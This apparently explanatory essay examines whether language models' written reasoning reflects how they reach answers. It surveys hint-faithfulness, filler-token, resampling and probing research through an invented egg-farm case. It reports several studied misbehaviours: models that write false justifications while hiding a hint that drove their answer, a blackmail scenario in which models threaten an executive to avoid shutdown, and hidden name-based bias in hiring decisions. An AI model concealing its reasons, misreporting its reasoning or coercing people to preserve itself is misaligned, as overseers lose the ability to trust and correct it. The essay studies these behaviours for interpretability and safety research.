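In ordinary English, an incoherent person contradicts himself or makes no sense. A critic writing as RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the technical term has little to do with that meaning. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A model that almost never errs can count as incoherent, as in the bottom row of the table. One of the researchers agreed in reply that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

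RobertM also argues that the original presentation made too much of mixed results on model size, and that experiments like these cannot predict how a superintelligent system would fail. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with size as inconsistent. A commenter defended the broader project, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should usually repeat the same mistake, so inconsistent errors are some evidence, perhaps weak, that a wrong goal is not the cause.

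The finding on length has a further problem, even when the comparison is between runs of the same question. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can be found for several. Long chains of thought would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering it, and we could learn little about the model from the correlation, even though it would be real.

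A more basic obstacle with a disputed moral answer is that bias can only be measured against a correct answer. Suppose we treat the 100 verdicts on the hens as answers to a two-option question. If approval is correct, the model is wrong 12% of the time and its error-incoherence is 0.88; if objection is correct, those figures are 88% and 0.12. The same answers therefore look like mostly random error or mostly consistent error depending on which verdict we assume is correct, which is what we were trying to assess.

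Even with an agreed target, the measure does not distinguish between very different causes of the same answer. If the producer's company treats approval as the correct answer, three models that object in all 100 runs all have a variance of 0 and the same bias. Yet one might work through the hens' living conditions each time and reject the plan on principle, another might repeat a verdict from its training, and the third might pick whichever option has the lower number in its vocabulary. A company trying to remove bias would be trying to remove the principled objection along with the artefact.

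### A reasoner torn between two good arguments

Those three models show that consistency is not sufficient for reasoning, though it might still be necessary. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tests choices between short-term and long-term rewards, argues that if a model's choice flips when the options change places or get new labels, the model is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference.

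That verdict is fair for a model that seemed to have a strong preference, but too strict for close decisions. Suppose the savings from the smaller cages would keep the farm in business, and the harm to the hens is real but moderate. A model that weighs both might approve in half its runs and object in the other half, with a sound argument each time. Its noise floor would be 50%, the highest possible with two answers. An irrelevant detail, such as which consideration comes first in the request, could tip it either way, as it could tip an undecided person. The argument that followed would be just as reasoned, as it would be after a random draw.

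Varying one's answer can even be the best policy in games where a predictable player loses, as a comment on RobertM's critique points out. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safest strategy is to choose each move a third of the time.

Some evidence suggests that models' inconsistent choices are more structured than random errors would be. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare pairs of jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and potential victims of a runaway car. Many choices were circular. In one set of comparisons, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

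Random errors around a single ranking cannot produce a stable circle like that, but a mixture of rankings can. If a model ranks three options ABC in a third of its runs, BCA in another third and CAB in the rest, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of consistent rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking, and often better.

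This is what we would expect if a model had several coherent, competing points of view, but other explanations fit too. Some models' answers about city populations also took several rankings to explain, and the likely cause there is confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent confirmation of the separate rankings, and that random errors linked across comparisons could look similar. The rankings might also come from the many authors whose opinions the model learned, and the model could be retrieving different views in different runs.

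To tell a torn reasoner from a coin toss, staff would have to look at the share of objections. Flip rates can't separate the two, because when responses to the original request split evenly, the formula gives 50% for every edit. Suppose staff add a typo in one version and cut the floor space for each hen by a further third in another. A coin would produce about 50 objections in 100 runs of either version. A torn reasoner should stay near 50 after the typo and rise well above it when the hens have less room.

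So a model can reason without giving the same answer every time. But if its answers depend on its reasons, the overall pattern of its answers should shift when the reasons change. If the pattern doesn't shift, we have good grounds to doubt that the model's stated reasons matter, at least if the change was large enough to affect a close decision. This is a harder test than repetition, but a model could still pass it by retrieving more of the complaints people make about very small cages.

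## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Suppose one of the 12 objections comes with a chain of thought arguing that the hens would have no room to spread their wings. Anyone who treats this text as the explanation for the verdict assumes that it accurately describes how the network reached the verdict, and that writing the text helped produce the verdict.

Either assumption can be true without the other. If the plan's effect on the hens had already led the network to object before it wrote the first word, the text could state that reason correctly without affecting the verdict. The text could also produce the verdict but omit what prompted it, such as the word "responsible" in the request.

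### Whether the text describes the process

Nobody has a full account of what a large network computes to check a chain of thought against, so researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and select the cases where the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused the switch in these cases, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

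In April 2025, Anthropic reported how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 mentioned a hint in their written reasoning when it had changed their answer. Some hints were bland, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others gave the answer after a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group that included the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission.

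Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its written steps would report them more faithfully. Claude began to mention the hint more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

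Newer models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that drove their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its hint-driven answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Acknowledgement was rarest when the hint was an earlier answer attributed to the model itself (35.5%) or a user's opinion (53.9%). The 53.9% figure is relevant to the egg producer because instructions that favour the cage plan are much like a user's opinion.

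These rates depend on the counting method. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 changed answers, the overall rate of acknowledgement ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence internally and suppress it in their answers. The keyword search is weak evidence for this, since a model can write about the professor's opinion without relying on it.

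Noise can also distort the count. A model that gets a hard question wrong may get it right on the next try with no help. If that next try included a hint pointing to the right answer, the experimenter would wrongly record a hidden influence. Hint experiments therefore need a noise floor, just as rewording experiments do.

Outsiders have trouble repeating the test on the strongest models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has kept its reasoning models' raw chains of thought private since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Outside researchers can therefore score only a summary, which may leave out a hint that the original mentioned.

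Anthropic concedes that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, it may be much harder for it to leave out the consideration that decided the answer, so the 25% figure shouldn't be applied to all written reasoning. But if none of the 12 chains of thought about the hens mentions the word "responsible", the figure is enough to make that poor evidence that the word had no effect. Staff should still delete the word and count the objections.

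### Dots, swapped traces and idle steps

Models usually give better answers when they write out intermediate steps. The content of the steps may be responsible, but the extra computation they allow might matter more. The network runs all its layers at each additional token, and attention lets the answer draw on the results.

Researchers can test whether a network needs the words in its reasoning by replacing them with filler, such as a row of dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small network to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because both columns add up to 10. The network did poorly when it had to answer at once, but was right 100% of the time when dots came before the answer. It could use each dot to add up one pair of numbers, check in the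 next layer whether a third number completed the set, and then collect the results at the answer.

Pfau and colleagues had to train the network specially to use dots, and dots did not improve the performance of two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Dots also have a theoretical limit. They let a network do more calculations in parallel, but unlike written steps, they don't let it feed a finished result back in as input. Written steps can therefore help with a long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one, in a way that dots cannot.

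Large models have since begun to use filler without special training. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") came first. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found much larger gains on linked equations. In a shortened example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find that da is 81 before it can calculate that 3da − 79 is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

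Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate values from the activations at the filler positions. When they copied those activations from one question into another, the answer changed in 34.7% of cases but became the other question's answer in only 6.4%. So the model was doing computation that nobody could have found by reading its output.

When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working on the same equations, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead of written working, the values were spread over the filler positions. The written working therefore looks more like a calculation carried out step by step as the model writes, and the results with dots don't imply that ordinary written reasoning is also filler.

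In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) from Kambhampati's group trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search program solving it, and the correct path. For a second set of networks, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with a search through a different maze. On new mazes of the kind used in training, networks trained with correct records found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for those trained with shuffled records and 10.0% for those trained without records. In one test on an unfamiliar type of maze, networks trained with shuffled records found a valid path 95.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for those trained with correct records.

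The researchers swapped the reasoning during training, and each network then wrote its own search records before answering. People sometimes describe this result as if the researchers had swapped the reasoning of a finished model and found no harm. The experiment shows that a network can learn to benefit from writing text unrelated to the problem, but it leaves open whether the text affects the answer in a model that learned from relevant reasoning.

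Valmeekam and colleagues took a network trained on correct search records and trained it further, rewarding only correct paths. Its accuracy on one type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A single wrong operation makes a whole record invalid, so many of the invalid records may have been mostly correct. Even so, the reward clearly did not keep the records valid. William Merrill, who worked on the dots experiment, told Quanta that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". Researchers who spoke to the magazine accepted that findings from small open models may not carry over to the newest ones.

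The figure that critics of written reasoning quote most often is that 30% to 60% of a model's steps have almost no effect on its answer. It comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, who revised the paper in 2026 to cover newer models. They slightly change the numbers in one step, stop the model there, and make it answer by adding the words "The final result is". They then measure how far the change has moved the probability of the model's original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, which tests whether the step is sufficient on its own. If the two movements are $E_1$ and $E_0$, the step's True-Thinking Score is

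$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_1| + |E_0|\right).$$

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The step's score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of math problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron's accuracy.

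This is good evidence that readers cannot treat every line as part of the computation, but weaker evidence that the model could have done without those lines. The model may have needed to try several approaches to find the one that worked, even if its answer depends only on that one. Stopping the model right after a step also hides any effect the step would have had on later text. For example, "Let's check this another way" contains no number to change and barely affects an answer forced out at that moment, yet it may decide what the model does next. Zhao and colleagues call the method approximate and note that it focuses on mathematics.

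### Regenerating from a chosen sentence

Resampling avoids the forced answer by letting the model finish. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the method on ten hard mathematics problems, and several of the same researchers took it further in *Thought Branches*. To test a sentence $S_i$ in a chain of thought, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep everything up to and including $S_i$, and have the model write 100 continuations. Call the final answers $A_{S_i}$.
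2. Keep only the text before $S_i$, and generate another 100 continuations. In each one, the model writes some new sentence $T_i$ where $S_i$ used to be. Call these answers $A'_{S_i}$.
3. Discard the continuations from step 2 in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, because in those the sentence never really went away. A program judges this by converting sentences into lists of numbers and comparing the lists.

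The counterfactual importance of the sentence is the distance between the two sets of answers:

$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

The symbol $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ over possible answers $a$, it is $\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

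When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. When they let it continue reasoning instead, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered most. A calculation may supply the answer and still be inevitable once the model has chosen a method.

There is a remaining difficulty, which is that a model may write the same thought a few lines later. If staff regenerate the text from just before "the hens would suffer", the model might discuss egg prices for a paragraph and then return to the hens. Macar and colleagues therefore keep cutting the text wherever the thought reappears and regenerating from there. The number of cuts before the thought stays away is the sentence's resilience. They also calculate a stricter measure of importance, using only the continuations in which nothing similar appears at any later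 position $j$:

$$\mathrm{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\, T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

### The blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a well-known experiment on misbehaviour. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" in their chains of thought. These sentences alone don't prove that the model blackmails Kyle in order to survive.

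The researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely to begin with, a divergence of that size would mean a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to make clear that the affair would come out, had more effect.

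So the most alarming sentences in these chains did little to produce the blackmail. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding and do not claim that the models lacked any drive to preserve themselves. Deleting the sentence about survival leaves the emails about the shutdown in place, and a model could respond to those without writing about its survival. Alex is also instructed to consider what its situation means for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", which may be why such sentences appear. Testing the motive itself would require removing the threat from the emails and counting the blackmail attempts again.

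The same reasoning applies to more appealing sentences. If a model writes "I care about these hens" and then objects to the cages, staff have no more reason to think the sentence caused the objection than they had with "My survival takes precedence".

### Why handwritten thoughts mislead

An easier method is to write a sentence, insert it into the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. But models often treat the inserted text as foreign. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by making seven kinds of edit at five points in the reasoning of nine open-weight models. The edits included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and an invented mathematical fact. In most cases the models still reached the right answer. After the researchers inserted a passage about slavery into one model's reasoning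 about two-digit numbers, the model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the numbers.

Models can correct errors in their written reasoning, which complicates a simple test of whether the steps matter. If someone inserts a false step and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the steps, or it may have corrected the error, in which case their content did matter. Researchers have to read what the model wrote after the edit to tell which happened.

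Edits can also mislead in the other direction. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far while keeping its meaning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The paraphrases had removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and checked themselves less. About 8% of sentences expressed doubt after a paraphrase, compared with about 15% normally. Someone who saw only the drop in accuracy might have thought the paraphrase had changed an important fact.

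Macar and colleagues compared inserted and resampled sentences in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They tested whether a thought that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern would deter the model. They wrote the inserted sentences by hand or took them from other chains of thought. To get the resampled sentences, they let the model continue many times from the chosen point and kept a continuation that expressed the intended idea. The inserted sentences had near-zero effects on the final decision. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some intended ideas they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing altogether.

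If staff typed "But the hens would suffer" into an approving chain of thought and the model still approved, they would learn little about what happens when the model writes such a sentence itself. Resampling also has a limit. If the model never mentions the hens at a given point in its reasoning, however many times staff regenerate the text, they have no sentence of the model's own to test there.

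### Moving reasoning to a different prompt

Experiments with hints show that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues studied how that influence reaches the answer and whether it passes through the text. They gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong option. On 40 questions, the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each of these, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

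Next they moved the reasoning to the same question without the hint. They put the first sentence of the chain after the question, generated 100 continuations and counted how many ended in the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted text grew, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so the increase came from the text alone. Across all the chains, the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the model does reason, but the hint influences many small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to double back. A reader looking for a single false sentence in such a chain may not find one.

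The gradual rise would be more informative if it were compared with the effect of chains of thought that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Those would probably also pull the model towards that answer as more of their text was transplanted. The experiment shows that the text carries the influence, but it provides less evidence about whether hinted text looks different from an ordinary mistake. The researchers also used one small model and chose questions on which the hint had worked.

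A second case involved a bias that nobody had planted. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant, and the researchers changed the applicant's name to suggest different genders and ethnicities while keeping the CV the same. Models almost never mention these characteristics in their reasoning. But the name affected which observations the model made, such as whether it called the applicant overqualified, and these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. The analysis also shows why it isn't enough to find sentences that correlate with a decision. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

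### Regenerating the objection about the hens

To test one of the 12 objections, staff would find the first sentence about suffering in its chain of thought. They would then generate 100 continuations from just after that sentence and 100 from just before it. Here are some invented results:

| Continuations | Number | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| From just after the sentence | 100 | 64 (64%) |
| From just before it, all | 100 | 33 (33%) |
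| From just before it, where the next sentence is again about suffering | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| From just before it, where the next sentence is about something else | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| Of those 70, where suffering comes up later | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Of those 70, where suffering never comes up | 45 | 2 (4%) |

The model objects in 64% of continuations when the sentence is included, compared with 20% when it writes about something else at that point. This gives an importance of about 0.41. For a verdict with only two options, the gap of 44 percentage points is easier to read, and unlike the divergence, it shows whether the sentence raises or lowers the objection rate. The gap is far too large to be due to chance with this many runs. The text before the sentence also had some influence, since the objection rate had already risen from 12% for the original request to 33% just before the sentence.

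The sentence looks even more influential in the bottom row, with an importance of about 0.81 on the stricter measure, but that figure may overstate its effect. A model already heading for approval has less reason to mention suffering, so the runs that don't mention it will include many that would have ended in approval anyway. This problem tends to exaggerate effects, so it matters less for a result near zero, such as the one for self-preservation.

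To measure resilience, staff would take the 25 runs in which suffering came up later, cut each one just before that point, and regenerate the rest, repeating this until suffering no longer came up. If one or two cuts were enough, the thought was passing. If it took 20 cuts, something kept leading the model back to it, perhaps the dimensions of the cage or a leading word in the request. Staff should also repeat the procedure on the other 11 objections and some of the approvals, because one chain of thought may not be typical.

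A gap of 44 points would be strong evidence against the view that the model had already decided and wrote the argument for show. But the model went straight to suffering in only 30 of the 100 runs that started just before the sentence, and random sampling determined which 30. The sentence can therefore cause the objection even if the model produced that sentence by chance.

The sentence may also have come from a cue in the request. Staff could delete "responsible" from the request and count how often the model still mentions suffering. They could then add the original reasoning to the edited request. If the model rarely wrote such reasoning without the word but still objected when the reasoning was supplied, then the word was prompting the reasoning, which in turn was producing the objections.

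Retrieval is the hardest explanation to exclude this way, because a line can also have high importance in a recited argument, as it might in Euclid's proof. A better test combines regeneration with a change in the facts. If staff enlarge the cages in the request, a model that is working from the plan should stop writing that the hens cannot spread their wings and drop the objections that rested on that point. A model reciting a familiar complaint might write the sentence anyway, but it could also pass the test by retrieval if people have written about cages of the new size.

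A small effect would be just as ambiguous. The outcome may have been nearly fixed early in the chain of thought, as Ri and colleagues found for many refusals of harmful requests. Another sentence may have made the same point. Or the network's activations may have compared the hens' suffering with the savings, with only part of that comparison written out, much as DeepSeek V3 solved equations with only a row of dots in place of written reasoning.

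## Probes: testing what information a network holds

A network's activations may contain a comparison that its chain of thought leaves out. Researchers look for such content with a probe, a small separate classifier that takes activations as input and predicts whether the text has some property, such as being about suffering. The classifier that Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals was a probe. Probing requires access to the activations, so the egg producer's staff would need an open-weight model or the developer's help.

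### A probe with two numbers

A real model has thousands of activations at each position in the text. Suppose that ours has two, and that staff record them for four invented sentences:

| Sentence | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The hen cannot stand | (4, 4) | 24 |
| The hen is bleeding | (6, 2) | 28 |
| The hen is brown | (0, 2) | 4 |
| The hen is indoors | (2, 0) | 8 |

The two sentences about suffering average (5, 3) and the two neutral ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the neutral average from the suffering average gives (4, 2), the direction in which the two groups differ. To score a text, the probe multiplies its first activation by 4 and its second by 2, then adds the results. The point halfway between the averages, (3, 2), scores 16, so the probe classes any text that scores above 16 as suffering. A new sentence with activations (5, 1) scores 22, so it is classed as suffering.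 Researchers call the probe linear because it only multiplies and adds.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe of this kind for each of six moral categories, including care and harm. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences. Each pair contained a moral sentence and a neutral one, matched for length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. The test pairs are essential because a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can fit almost any labelling of the 64 training sentences, including a random one. A probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe learns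 those labels too.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) come closest to a ready-made suffering probe in *The Pain Axis*. They subtracted averages, much as in the example, using sentences about pain and control sentences about topics such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. In 25 open-weight models, a pain sentence not used to build the probe scored higher than a control sentence between 91% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

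Staff could run such a probe at the end of the request about the cages, before the model writes anything. A high score would suggest that the network already represented suffering, so the random draw did not introduce the subject. But all 100 runs start from essentially the same activations, so the 88 approvals would score as high as the 12 objections. Scores diverge later, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses probes to track how strongly concepts are represented through a text. But by then the texts also differ, so a high score may mean only that the model has just written "suffer".

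### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concept that somebody trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts, called features, without anyone naming them first. It is a second neural network, which learns to rebuild the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of the first from a few items on a long list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}.$$

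Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is (zero or more), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity in the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two penalties. One autoencoder in the experiments below turns 768 activations into 49,152 features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In the hen case, staff might find a feature labelled "animal suffering" active before an objection. They might instead find one labelled "campaign slogans", which would suggest retrieval.

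Feature labels can mislead. In three models, Tagliabue and colleagues picked out 110 features that seemed to respond to sentences about pain, and found that none tracked pain reliably. Of seven features whose labels mentioned pain, only one became active, in one or two of 15 comparisons. The models evidently held this information somewhere, since they completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain".

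A feature for reasoning would be even more useful, and several groups have reported finding such features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested candidate features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. A feature that responds to the word "wait" will look like a reasoning feature, because models write "wait" when they reason.

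For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote unreasoned passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all three of the researchers' criteria: responding to reasoning, ignoring phrases that merely accompany it, and still responding when the reasoning is paraphrased. Ma and colleagues suggest that the penalty on active features partly explains this. A fixed cue can be represented with little penalty, while reasoning varies widely in form and would need many weakly active features. Their result is therefore evidence against single reasoning features in these autoencoders, but it provides little evidence about whether the models reason.

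### Present but not used

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. A network that processes the word "hen" may encode that hens are birds, lay eggs and can suffer, yet use none of these facts to reach its verdict on the cages.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, created a clear case of this by adding the pain direction to the activations of three open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asking them whether anything had changed. At the last token before the answer, a probe distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The same probing method reached only 58% to 77% when given the altered text without the injected state, so most of the signal was not in the words. In this main experiment, the models almost never named pain, even though the information was available where the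 answer began.

The same direction did affect a different choice, in which one model had to either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction added, and in at most 29% with the sadness direction. A network can therefore use information for one answer but not for another, so staff would have to find out whether the suffering signal affects this verdict.

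One approach is to remove the signal and see what changes. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain direction, 24 of 25 models responded to hostile messages essentially as before. They point out that the models had shown no distress before the removal, so there was little to change. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations, but *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some directions that detect a concept very well suppress it when added.

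### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Out of 1,000 tests where there is no real effect, about 50 will still pass at the 5% level.

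*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a neural network. In place of the salmon, the researchers used BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for signs of whether each review was favourable. Many components of the activations correlated with the verdict at the 5% level, again without correction, and a simple probe predicted the verdict better than chance.

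Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but the probe succeeds because even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers, which the random layers scramble without erasing. A probe can therefore learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be unfavourable, even though the network has not computed anything about the film.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

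- Estimation error: the finding depends on the seed, the data or the settings, or on running many tests without correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatched claim: the researchers measure one thing and claim another, for example that a network computes a concept because a probe can read it.

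Random BERT involves both estimation error and a mismatched claim. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem because better statistics cannot fix it, and it also affects experiments that intervene on a network.

### Random networks and pure noise

Sparse autoencoders can find features that seem interpretable even in a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score a feature, one language model described what activated it, and a model then used that description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features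 from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers represented a word with new random numbers each time it appeared.

In random networks, the autoencoder features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in the later layers. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture learned computation in trained networks, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of it.

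Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and froze part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The autoencoder still scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of four popular designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

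Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, reversed Heap and colleagues' approach by giving a trained network meaningless input. They ran 1.3 million images of pure random noise through an image-recognition network and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then tested the autoencoders' features on 50,000 ordinary photographs. Many features responded selectively to photographs that shared a theme.

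Given the work on random networks, coherent-looking features alone are weak evidence. Suresh and colleagues also ran a stronger test, in which they added a feature's direction to the activations for 32 unrelated photographs. They counted the feature as steerable only if the network then gave all 32 the feature's own label. A minority of the features passed, mostly in the early and middle layers. So some of the directions recovered from noise correspond to something the trained network uses to label images.

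Results for text were similar. Shuffling the words of a passage activated an average of 81 more features, at the peak, in a small language model. In another experiment, a model summarised 1,006 articles, and its activations on the article alone predicted with 73% accuracy whether the summary would be more or less faithful than the median. Suppressing ten features lowered the average score for invented content from 0.91 to 0.72 in the worst quarter of cases. The researchers chose those cases because their first summaries were bad, so almost any change might have improved the average somewhat. The fall is best compared with the effect of suppressing ten features at random.

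Random BERT and the random language models show that a method can report structure that did not come from training. The noise images show that a trained network can respond to meaningless input with activity that has real meaning on other inputs. In the case of the hens, staff might mistake a feature that tracks only the word "cage" for one that represents suffering. Or the feature might really represent suffering, but a garbled line in the request might have activated it. The staff would then have read the network correctly, but the objection would still have begun as noise.

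### Testing against null models

A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism that the researcher is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a measure in advance, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Make $B$ null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights $B$ times.
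3. Run the identical analysis on each, training a new probe every time.
4. Compare the trained network's result with the null results as well as with guessing, to see how large the difference is.
5. Count the null models that do at least as well as the trained network. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

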